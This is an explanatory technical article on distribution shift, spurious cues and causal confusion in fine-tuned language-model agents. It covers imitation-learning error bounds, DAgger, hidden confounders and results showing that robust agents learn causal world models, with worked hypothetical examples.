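# Distribution Shift and Spurious Learning in Fine-Tuned Language-Model Agents

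## How agents are fine-tuned and which states they meet

A language-model agent is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, that acts in an environment over many turns. At each turn it reads an observation, such as a web page or the output of a program, and issues an action, such as a command or a call to a software tool. Developers often fine-tune a general model for this work, which means they continue its training on examples of the tasks they care about or on the model's own attempts at them. The situations the agent meets afterwards always differ somewhat from those in training, and researchers call this difference distribution shift. Spurious learning is one way the shift does harm. An agent may have learned to rely on features that merely accompanied the right actions in training and that may accompany wrong actions elsewhere.

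Most of the direct evidence on how often this happens comes from open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### One household task

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text simulation of household chores that many later studies use. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) gives the example of a task in which the agent must place a cooled lettuce on a countertop. A successful agent issues "go to countertop 1", reads that a lettuce is there, and issues "take lettuce 1 from countertop 1". It then walks to the fridge, issues "cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1", and carries the lettuce back. If a command fails, the simulator returns only "Nothing happens".

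Suppose the agent goes to the fridge first and tries to cool a lettuce it has not picked up. The kitchen stays as it was, but the failed command and the reply now stand in the text that the agent reads before its next action. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the agent's state at turn t as this whole history:

s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

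Here x is the task, each a is an earlier action and each o is the observation that followed it. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state; for a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. Any reasoning the model writes between commands is also part of the state. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points out that such "thoughts" do not change the environment but do change the context for everything after them.

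Two agents can stand at the same fridge holding the same lettuce and be in different states, because one has three failed commands in its history. This difference matters in practice. Yao, Zhao and colleagues show a prompted rather than fine-tuned agent that looks for a pepper shaker at a sink where there is none, then keeps issuing commands as if it had found one. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat a failed one, because the failure message carries no useful information. They added a search over alternative commands to get it unstuck.

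A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one attempt. The state distribution is how often each state occurs when a given policy acts in a given environment. Changing either the policy or the environment can change this distribution.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Imitation fine-tuning, also known as behaviour cloning or trajectory-SFT (for supervised fine-tuning), trains the model to reproduce an expert's actions. The expert can be a person. For language-model agents it is commonly a stronger model, and Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, describe the standard recipe: the stronger model acts in the environments, developers may filter the resulting trajectories, and the smaller model trains on what remains. Training minimises the loss

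L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | s) ], where s and a come from the expert's trajectories.

The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and E for an average. An action is a string of tokens, or word pieces, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to every token the expert wrote, given all the text before it. Each turn of each trajectory therefore trains the model on every token the expert wrote, but only in states the expert reached. If the expert never tried to cool a lettuce it was not holding, the data contain no example of what to do after that mistake.

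Reinforcement fine-tuning lets the model attempt the tasks itself and scores the result. The aim, as Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write it, is to maximise

J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ], where τ is a trajectory from the model's own attempts

and R(τ) is a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the attempt. The basic update follows the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

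Reinforcement learning raises the probability of every action in a successful attempt, including actions that did nothing useful. GRPO, the most common version for language models, compares several attempts at the same task and lowers the probability of the below-average ones. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the comparison gives no training signal.

Li and colleagues show that both methods fit one formula. Both adjust the log-probability of actions in states, but they differ in where the states and actions come from and how much each one counts.

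| Method | States come from | Actions come from | Weight on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation fine-tuning | the expert's trajectories | the expert | always 1 |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | the model's own attempts | the model | how much better than expected the action turned out |

On-policy data consists of trajectories, or parts of trajectories, that the model produces while it is being trained. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses such data by design, so the model trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. But the states it meets still come from the training environment, such as a particular shop, household or code base. If that environment later changes, this training does not guarantee that the model will perform well in the new one.

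### Where researchers test agents

The same few test environments recur throughout the research:

- ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks of six types, with 140 test tasks in rooms that also occur in training and 134 in rooms that do not.
- WebShop, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request.
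- SciWorld, short for ScienceWorld, is a text simulation of school science experiments, such as boiling a substance or finding out whether an object conducts electricity.
- BabyAI is a simple grid world in which the agent follows short instructions about moving around and handling objects.
- TextCraft is a text game about crafting Minecraft items, often by way of intermediate items.
- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
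- SWE-bench takes real bug reports and requests from software projects on GitHub; the agent edits the code, and tests decide whether its patch works.

Developers train an agent in held-in environments and keep held-out environments for testing only. Xi and colleagues note that most evidence for reinforcement fine-tuning comes from training and testing in the same environment, often on closely overlapping tasks.

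### Why deployment differs from training

An agent can reach unfamiliar states for several unrelated reasons. Its own errors can lead it there even if the world hasn't changed. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose policy has learned that the previous action predicts the current one. If the car brakes by mistake, that braking becomes an input to the policy, so the car keeps braking. Such errors can accumulate over a long task.

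A task can be new because the user asks for a different object or uses vaguer words. A changed interface keeps the task the same but alters the names, formats and descriptions through which the agent reads the environment and calls actions. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on tool-using agents in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* One of their interface changes renames the field that holds a tool's inputs from "arguments" to "args". A more severe one replaces the tool's name with a random label, so the agent must rely on the tool's documentation to identify it.

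When an environment's dynamics change, the same action has a different effect. Lv and colleagues change a tool to multiply a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5 and update its description, but they don't change how it is called. An agent that reads the description can adjust, but one that has memorised the old factor will get the arithmetic wrong even though its call is valid.

The hardest difference to notice arises when the expert saw facts that the log omits. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the log contains a prize. A model trained on this log without the expert's knowledge picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

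In use, these differences are hard to tell apart. Lv and colleagues stress that a single odd observation enters the agent's history and influences every later decision, so an interface change at turn 3 can cause a planning failure at turn 12. Separating the differences is still useful because a fix for one may not help with another. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world and found that their ranking depended on which part of the interaction had changed. The algorithms were not language models, but the caution about broad claims of "robustness" applies to language-model agents too.

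### Covariate shift, concept shift and causal confusion

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what stays fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For an agent, this means that different states occur but the right action in each state is unchanged. The failed command at the fridge is purely covariate shift, because the sensible next step was always to go and pick up the lettuce, but training never covered that situation.

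Under concept shift, the relation between what the agent observes and the right action changes. If a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 without telling the agent, the state looks the same as before, but the old answer is now wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift because no method can handle arbitrary changes in that relation without some further learning. If the shop adds the new rule to the agent's instructions, the state changes too, and it again contains the information needed to choose the right action.

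A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but does not make it right. Such cues often predict the action because of a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. The confounder may not be recorded in the data. Causal confusion occurs when a learned policy relies on a spurious cue instead of the features that determined the expert's action.

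The term "causal confusion" comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well but is useless when the model is driving. The paper also cites other researchers' driving experiments in a video-game simulator. A policy with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than a policy without it, but had about twice as many collisions when driving (6.49 against 3.38).

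Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the experiments of de Haan and colleagues had no true confounder, because every relevant variable was recorded. Plain imitation would have found the right policy, given unlimited data that covered all states and a model able to represent the expert. They therefore attribute the failures to covariate shift that the policy's own actions make worse, but grant that a truly unobserved confounder would do damage even with unlimited data.

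The two accounts are closer than the argument suggests, because covariate shift exposes a policy's learned reliance on a cue. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats this family of failures as unsolved under either name. One such failure, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action, is an obvious hazard for agents whose state contains every command they have issued.

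### A refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop fine-tunes an agent on 1,000 past refund cases. The shop refunds damaged items and no others. Staff have put a "priority" tag on some cases, mostly those with damaged items, so the presence or absence of the tag matches whether the item is damaged in 980 of the 1,000 cases. Damage is thus a common cause of the tag and the refund. Later the shop also starts tagging loyal customers' cases, and the tag then matches damage in 60% of cases.

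| Rule the agent has learned | Held-out cases like the training data | Cases in use |
|---|---|---|
| Refund if the tag is present | 98% correct | 60% correct |
| Refund if the item is damaged | 100% correct | 100% correct |

The damage rule gives a lower training loss than the tag, but not by much. Suppose that half the cases deserve a refund and that the tag errs equally often in both directions. An agent that guesses blindly then has a loss of 0.693 per case (the natural logarithm of 2), while one that follows the tag with 98% confidence has a loss of 0.098, which is 86% lower. The tag is also easier to find, because it is a single word, whereas the damage may be mentioned anywhere in a customer's rambling message. The tag is wrong in only 20 cases, which a large model could memorise.

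An ordinary held-out test, using cases set aside from the same 1,000 or collected in the same period, can barely distinguish the two rules. A test of 100 cases will contain two disagreements on average, and about 13% of such tests will contain none. A developer who sees 98% accuracy has little reason to look further, but the same agent gets 40 of every 100 cases wrong in use. Gu and colleagues similarly note that, on an agent benchmark's original interface, an agent that has learned what its tools do can score the same as one that has learned the interface's surface patterns. Spurious cues do not always cause errors. In *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it, and it performs well as long as the bowl stays there.

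The kind of shift the shop has caused depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole case, including both tag and damage, the right decision is unchanged and only the mix of cases is new, which is covariate shift. If the input is the tag alone, its relation to the right decision has moved from 98% to 60%. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark that varies how often a misleading colour agrees with the label, classifies this as concept shift. The distinction matters in practice if the log omits the damage, for example because clerks judged it from photographs that nobody saved. The tag is then the best evidence in the record, and another 100,000 cases of the same kind would not reveal a better rule.

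When the damage is recorded, testers can tell the two rules apart by collecting cases in which the tag and the damage disagree. The tag rule scores 0% on these cases and the damage rule scores 100%, so a few dozen are enough. But testers have to suspect that the agent relies on the tag before they know to look for such cases.

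## How small errors and hidden causes mislead an imitator

An agent trained by imitation can copy its expert almost perfectly and still do badly on its own. Its rare mistakes may lead it into states that the expert's demonstrations don't cover, or the expert may have acted on facts that aren't in the training data. Most of the theory comes from robotics and causal inference, but it applies to any policy, including a language model.

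### How a 1% error rate can cost half a task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's extra cost over the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 (a good step) and 1 (a wasted one). Let e be the average fraction of steps in the expert's trajectories at which the imitator would choose a different action from the expert's. The imitator's expected total cost is then at most eT² above the expert's.

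To see why, follow the imitator up to its first mistake. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has met only the expert's states, and the measured error rates apply. If e_t is the error rate at step t, the first mistake comes at step t with probability at most e_t. After that the imitator may be in states that its training never covered, and e puts no limit on what it does there. In the worst case it wastes every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. The rates e_1 to e_T average e, so they add up to eT, and

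expected extra cost ≤ (e_1 + … + e_T) · T = eT · T = eT².

With an error rate of 0.01 and a task of 50 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 50² = 25 wasted steps, or half the task. If each mistake wasted one step and had no further effect, the expected number of wasted steps would be 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives a small example that almost reaches the bound. One action in the start state leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a dead end with no reward. The expert always picks the first. The imitator picks the second with probability eT and makes no mistakes in the rewarding state, so its average error rate over the expert's T steps is exactly e. If it picks the second, it stays in the dead end, which is absent from its training data. The expected loss is therefore eT(T − 1),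 or 24.5 for the figures above.

This example puts a whole task's worth of errors into the first step, where a mistake causes the greatest loss. If the imitator errs 1% of the time at every step and fails at every step after its first mistake, the expected loss is 10.9 steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula from a sequence-prediction problem that gives 9.4 mistakes for the same figures. The formula applies when each item depends on the one before, so one error makes all later items wrong until another happens to reverse it. Both figures are well below 25 but still about twenty times the loss from isolated errors.

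### Asking the expert about the imitator's own states

The quadratic bound is so high because the error rate on the expert's states does not measure what the imitator does in other states. Ross and colleagues therefore use e′, the error rate on the states the imitator reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The imitator's extra cost is then at most uTe′, which grows in proportion to T as long as u does not grow with T.

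In the proof, the imitator acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later raises the cost by at most u times the chance that the imitator errs at that step. After T such moves, the imitator does the whole task, and the cost has risen by at most uTe′.

For e′ = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 0.5 steps if u is 1, 2.5 if u is 5, and 25 if u is 50. In ALFWorld, trying to cool a lettuce that the agent isn't holding wastes about one step, so u is small. In Sokoban, a bad push can waste all the remaining steps, so u can be as large as the number of steps left. In that case, the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one.

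DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues designed to make e′ small:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
2. In round i, let the expert and the current policy share control. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability β_i and the current policy chooses it otherwise.
3. Record every state that comes up.
4. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, and add the states and answers to the dataset. The label is always the expert's answer, even where the current policy was in control.
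5. Train the next policy on the whole dataset, including all earlier rounds.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

Usually β_1 is 1, so the first round is ordinary imitation. In the simplest version, β is 0 from the second round on, so the learner chooses every action and the expert only labels the states it visits with the actions the expert would have taken.

The theorem guarantees that some policy in the sequence has a cost that exceeds the expert's by at most uTe_N plus a constant. Here e_N is the error of the single best policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states that the rounds produced. This bound restores linear growth only if several conditions hold. The expert must be able to answer in any state. Mistakes must be recoverable, so that u stays small. The policy class must contain a policy that imitates the expert well on both the learner's states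 and the expert's. The expert's share of control must shrink fast enough. The training loss must be strongly convex, which roughly means it has one bowl-shaped minimum. Neural networks do not satisfy this last condition, so the theorem can guide work on language models but does not guarantee the result for them.

The theorem also requires many rounds, on the order of u²T² with a few trajectories per round, or about 2,500 for a 50-step task with u = 1. Far fewer were enough when Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps by the human expert, because the laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. The policy trained with DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15.

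In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck against one because its training data had no examples starting from that position. DAgger added such positions to the data, and the imitator learned to get out of them. DAgger did slightly better when the expert kept some control in the early rounds (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980), possibly because the first policies otherwise filled the dataset with near-identical scenes of Mario stuck in one place.

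DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where the policy reads a word letter by letter and its previous guess is only a small part of its input. Ordinary training got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger got 85.5%. An agent that reads its entire history is much more like the policies that played the games, because its earlier actions affect much more of its input. This is one reason Li and colleagues applied DAgger to language models.

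### When the length of the task stops mattering

The bound eT² takes the error rate as given and leaves out how quickly it falls as the imitator sees more expert trajectories, which matters greatly for long tasks. Under suitable assumptions, the penalty for task length disappears and ordinary imitation is enough.

Suppose the expert is deterministic, so that it always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose also that the imitator chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's, and that one set of parameters serves every step, so that Π does not grow with T. Let R be the largest total reward that a trajectory can earn. If the imitator minimises the usual log-probability loss on n independent expert trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − δ

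expected reward lost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The formula does not include T, so with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for success, the loss is at most 0.085 whether the task takes 5 steps or 500. If every step has its own reward, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T.

The argument counts whole trajectories instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a trajectory. The imitator loses nothing on trajectories where it never departs and at most R on the others, so its expected loss is at most R · ρ. Since the two behave identically until they first disagree, ρ is the same whether the imitator or the expert is in control. Training on the expert's states therefore also limits the imitator's errors on its own states. The log-probability loss, summed over a trajectory, measures how well the imitator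 predicts the whole trajectory, and minimizing it makes ρ shrink in proportion to 1/n.

This is consistent with the dead-end example, in which the imitator takes the wrong first action with probability eT however long it trains. An imitator trained on 1,000 trajectories has 1,000 examples of the right first action, and if it can represent the expert's policy, it will learn to take that action nearly always.

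Under the same assumptions, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot do better in general. In some problems with only two states and two actions, every method, interactive or not, loses on the order of T/n when each step carries a reward. Interaction can still help in particular cases, such as when the policy uses separate parameters at each step.

How far this applies to language-model agents depends mostly on whether the imitator can represent the expert. A model of 4 billion parameters may be unable to reproduce the choices of a much larger one, and more trajectories will not remove the remaining error. The racing game is probably an example of this limit, because its policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which is a poor match for a human driver. A teacher model that samples its actions is also not deterministic. For such experts the loss falls only as 1/√n, so halving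 it takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. The loss is still independent of T if the only reward is for final success.

One assumption fits language models well, because the same network chooses the action at every turn. But Π is so large for a large network that the formula gives no useful number. The formula still supports the qualitative point that long tasks do not by themselves make imitation fail. Error can still grow quadratically with task length if the student cannot match the teacher, and DAgger is then worth the extra effort.

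### A tail light missing from the footage

We have assumed so far that the imitator reads everything the expert read. If it doesn't, even a perfect copy of the expert's recorded behaviour can fail.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with drones that film motorway traffic from above. A developer wants to use the footage to learn when a car should accelerate. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions, but not the tail light of the car in front, which human drivers also watch.

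*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) reduces the example to a single hidden coin flip. The car in front brakes half the time. The driver sees its tail light, accelerates only when that car is not braking, and so always earns the full reward of 1. In the footage, the driver accelerates half the time for no visible reason. The imitator reproduces this rate exactly, but accelerates at random. Its choice is therefore right only half the time, and its expected reward is 0.5.

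Another million hours of footage would only give a more precise estimate of the 50% acceleration rate. The imitator already has the lowest loss possible from this record. No larger model or other policy using the same inputs could do better, because in this example nothing the camera records is related to the tail light. DAgger would not help either, because an expert labeling the imitator's states will answer "accelerate" for half of them and "hold back" for the other half, and the recorded states look the same in both groups. The developer has to record the tail light or something that reveals it.

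An unrecorded influence on the expert is harmless if it is connected to the outcome only through the expert's actions. If drivers accelerated or held back on a whim, and the whim had nothing to do with traffic, an imitator that did each equally often would do as well as they did. Zhang and colleagues give an exact criterion. Given a diagram of which variables influence which, an imitator is guaranteed to match the expert if and only if some set of recorded variables accounts for every link between action and reward other than the action's own effect. Even when the criterion fails, the particular probabilities in the data sometimes make imitation possible.

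Companies often withhold the reasoning that a teacher language model writes before it acts, so a student trains on the actions alone. By the criterion, this missing reasoning is not a harmful hidden cause if the teacher had no private information about the task. The reasoning then affects the outcome only through the actions, and the student can in principle match the teacher without seeing it. The same does not hold for a human expert who has just spoken to a colleague, because the colleague's information bears directly on which action will work.

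The tail-light example was designed to be extreme. Bareinboim and colleagues also drew 10,000 random causal models for each of four diagrams and compared ways of choosing the imitator's inputs. In the diagram where no method can guarantee success, ordinary imitation fell short of the expert by only 0.19% on average. In another diagram, the gap was 0.13% for an imitator that used every available variable and 0.04% for one whose inputs were chosen by the criterion. Hidden causes do serious damage when the outcome depends heavily on them, which is rare in random models. It may be more common in real tasks, because people consult experts when private knowledge decides the outcome.

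### An agent's own choices as false evidence

A hidden cause can do further harm in a task with many steps. A sequence model, which predicts each item from all the items before it, can learn to infer what the expert knew from what the expert did. This works while the expert is acting. Ortega and colleagues argue that it fails once the model acts for itself, because the model then treats its own choices as if an informed expert had made them. They call these errors auto-suggestive delusions. The simplest case is their two-box example, in which a model opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find a prize.

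The mathematics is one application of Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a an action and o the observation that follows. If an expert who knows θ chose the action, then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is the evidence in the expert's choice. An agent that does not know θ has no such evidence in its own choice, so the correct rule leaves that factor out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

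The notation do(a) marks an action that someone set from outside, as in an experiment. A model trained on the expert's log learns the first rule and keeps applying it to its own actions.

A hypothetical repair task shows how serious this problem can be. One of two servers, A or B, is faulty, with equal odds. The expert knows which one from a phone call that isn't in the log, and at each step restarts the faulty server with 90% probability, regardless of what happened earlier. Restarting the faulty server clears the error 75% of the time. Restarting the other one has no effect, but the error clears by itself 25% of the time. Suppose someone has restarted A and the error persists.

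| Failed restarts of A | Chance that A is faulty if the expert chose A | Chance that A is faulty if an uninformed agent chose A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

Each failed restart of A cuts the odds that A is the faulty server by a factor of three, but each time the expert chooses A, those odds rise by a factor of nine. A model that has learned the middle column will therefore assign a higher probability to A being faulty after every failed restart. After one failure, it restarts A again with probability 70%. An agent that didn't treat its own choice as evidence would do so with probability 30%.

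This resembles what Shridhar and colleagues observed in ALFWorld, where agents kept repeating a failed command. But a simple habit of copying the previous action would look the same, so the repetition alone does not show that a model is drawing false inferences.

Ortega and colleagues propose having the model act during training while the expert, who knows the hidden fact, supplies the action it would have taken. The model trains on the expert's answers and treats its own earlier actions only as part of the history. Because the model chose those actions without knowing θ, they carry no information about θ, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence of it. In the server example, after a failed restart of A, the model would see the expert choose A in 30% of cases, which is the correct rate.

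DAgger collects such answers once the learner has full control, but its dataset also keeps the states that the expert reached in the first round, where the figure is 70%. If the two kinds of state were equally common, the model would learn 50%. A large share of expert control therefore matters more when the expert has private information. Even the ideal remedy, which stops the model from misreading its own actions, cannot supply the content of the phone call.

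### Causal confusion or feedback

Hidden causes and accumulating errors can both produce an imitator that predicts the expert's actions well but performs badly. Researchers disagree about which one causes the failures reported as causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues' standard example is a driving policy that brakes when a dashboard light comes on. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses a similar example to show how more data can make imitation worse, where "more data" means an additional input, the light, rather than more trajectories.

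Spencer and colleagues attribute the dashboard-light error to covariate shift driven by feedback, not to a hidden cause, since the learner's own braking turns the light on. They propose a remedy that requires no causal analysis, which is to use a simulator to find out which states the learner reaches and then give more weight to the expert demonstrations that resemble them. The expert doesn't need to be consulted again, but the demonstrations must contain at least some such states. They also found that plain imitation did very well on the usual test problems, and concluded that those problems were too easy to reveal the harder forms of the failure.

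The term "causal confusion" has since spread to cases that fit neither description. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a small network learns to correct a robot's existing policy from a human operator's interventions. Its training target is the operator's action minus the action the existing policy proposed. If the network also receives the proposed action as an input, it can subtract that action exactly and must then predict the operator's action from scratch. The paper proves that learning the correction then has the same solutions as learning the operator's action directly, and calls this causal confusion. But a large enough network with enough data would learn to act like the operator, which would be a good result. A small network with a few interventions cannot learn that much, and leaving out the proposed action makes its task easier.

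More expert trajectories will not show which account is right, because they did not improve the kart imitator, which lacked examples of recovery, and would not improve the driving imitator, which cannot see the tail light. A low error on held-out expert data is more informative. It rules out the simplest kind of hidden cause, since the tail-light imitator would predict the driver's choices no better than chance. But it does not rule out the kind in the server example, where the expert's earlier actions reveal much of what the expert knew.

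A better test is to ask the expert about pairs of states with identical records, one from the expert's own trajectories and one from the learner's. If the record contains everything relevant, the expert's answers will agree, training on them will close the gap, and feedback-driven shift is the correct diagnosis. For example, when the road is clear and the dashboard light is on, the right action is not to brake, whoever caused the light to come on. If the expert is using an unrecorded fact, the answers can differ. For example, after a failed restart of server A, the expert would choose A again in about 70 of 100 states from the expert's trajectories and in about 30 of 100 from the learner's.

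The test requires an expert who still has the private information when answering, which is rarely possible with old logs, but it is unnecessary if the expert is another language model that receives the same history as the agent. That model's action probabilities depend only on the history. A stronger teacher may have learned much more than its student, but that gap is a problem of the student's capacity and training data, not a hidden cause. A hidden cause can still arise if the teacher receives information the student never will, such as the reference solution to a programming task.

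## Whether an agent that withstands shifts must have a causal model

If an agent keeps succeeding when its circumstances change, it is natural to infer that it has learned what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this inference in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, but only for agents that succeed under every shift in a very large class. That class contains far more shifts than any practical test could cover, so we can conclude little from the proof about an agent that has passed a few tests.

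### What Richens and Everitt proved

A causal model consists of a graph and a set of probabilities. The graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The probabilities give the chance of each value of a variable for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying them gives the chance of any overall state of affairs:

P(v_1, …, v_n) = P(v_1 | causes of v_1) × … × P(v_n | causes of v_n).

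An intervention changes one of these factors and leaves the others alone. Correlations alone don't show what an intervention will do. For example, hot pumps may fail often because heat breaks them or because failing pumps heat up. Cooling the pump helps only in the first case.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the environment. They assume the decision doesn't affect the environment variables that matter for the utility. This holds for a program that labels X-rays, but not for a robot that moves things. They also assume the best policy depends on how likely different states of the environment are, since otherwise one fixed rule would work under every shift. The causal model must include every common cause of its variables, but the agent doesn't have to observe every variable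 in the model.

A shift in this setting is a local intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that depends on no other variable. It may fix the value, add a constant to it, or flip it from true to false. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise under it. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment, and who must assess them without first experimenting on them. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that shift:

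δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy].

If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all tasks of this kind, its policies determine the full causal model of everything that affects the utility, including the graph. If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. The approximate graph may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, a nearly correct causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret.

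The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases. For example, a variable might change the spread of the utility but never its average, so no decision would depend on it.

The forum post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* uses induction to give the intuition for why a robust agent needs a causal model. To control the utility despite disturbances, the agent must know how the utility's direct causes affect it. Something may disturb those causes too, so the agent must also know what affects them, and so on back through the causal graph.

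### How an agent's choices reveal the model

In the proof, an investigator varies the mixture of interventions until the agent's decision changes. Each mixture at which the decision changes gives an equation for the unknown probabilities.

In a hypothetical example, an agent decides every morning whether to order a spare pump. Ordering doesn't affect whether the installed pump fails that day. The utility is 1 if the agent orders and the pump fails, or if it doesn't order and the pump works, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is therefore to order when the chance of failure is above 50%.

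The investigator wants to know how often an overheated pump fails. She tells the agent that with probability q someone will make the pump overheat, and that otherwise someone will keep it working whatever happens. The chance of failure is then q times the failure rate of an overheated pump. If the agent starts to order when q passes 62.5%, that rate must be 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%. She can learn the rest of the model from two similar questions.

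| What happens with probability q | What happens otherwise | q at which the decision changes | Chance of failure this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone overheats the pump | Someone keeps it working | 62.5% | 80% if overheated |
| Someone keeps the pump cool | Someone breaks it | 55.6% | 10% if cool |
| Nobody interferes | Someone breaks it | 72.5% | 31% on an ordinary day |

Forcing the pump to overheat raises the chance of failure from 31% to 80%, so overheating causes failure. If failure caused overheating and not the reverse, forcing the pump to overheat would leave the chance at 31%. It also follows from these figures that the pump overheats on 30% of ordinary days, since 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%. The investigator learned all this from a series of yes-or-no decisions about ordering, without ever asking about temperature.

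An imperfect agent makes the switching points less precise. With a regret of up to 0.1, it may choose either way whenever the chance of failure is between 45% and 55%, so the estimate of 80% could fall anywhere from 73% to 89%. With a regret of up to 0.01, the estimate would be within one percentage point. Richens and Everitt tested a procedure of this kind on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and measured how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities changed with the agent's regret.

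### Decisions that affect the environment

The theorem's first assumption is that the agent's actions don't change its environment, but almost everything a language-model agent does changes its environment. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that occupies a lane and so affects the traffic around it. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplified the proofs.

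Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved the extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They too recover the causal model by querying optimal policies, and their algorithm can use causal knowledge the investigator already has. They also apply the results to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state, a setting much closer to that of a language-model agent.

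The switching point can also reveal the effect of the agent's own action. Suppose the agent now decides whether to service an overheated pump. Servicing costs 0.2, a failure costs 1, and servicing lowers the chance of failure from 80% to 30%. The pump is in this condition with probability q, and otherwise someone keeps it working. Servicing is worth its cost when q × (0.8 − 0.3) is more than 0.2, so the agent's decision changes at q = 40%. An investigator who knows the costs and observes this switching point can divide 0.2 by 0.4 to find that servicing lowers the chance of failure by 50 percentage points.

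### Agents that reach long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes competence at many goals instead of robustness to shifts. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

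From the policy of such an agent, an investigator can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this bound for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| Longest goal the agent handles | Error bound if P is 50% | Error bound if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sub-goals | 25 percentage points | 4.9 points |
| 100 sub-goals | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
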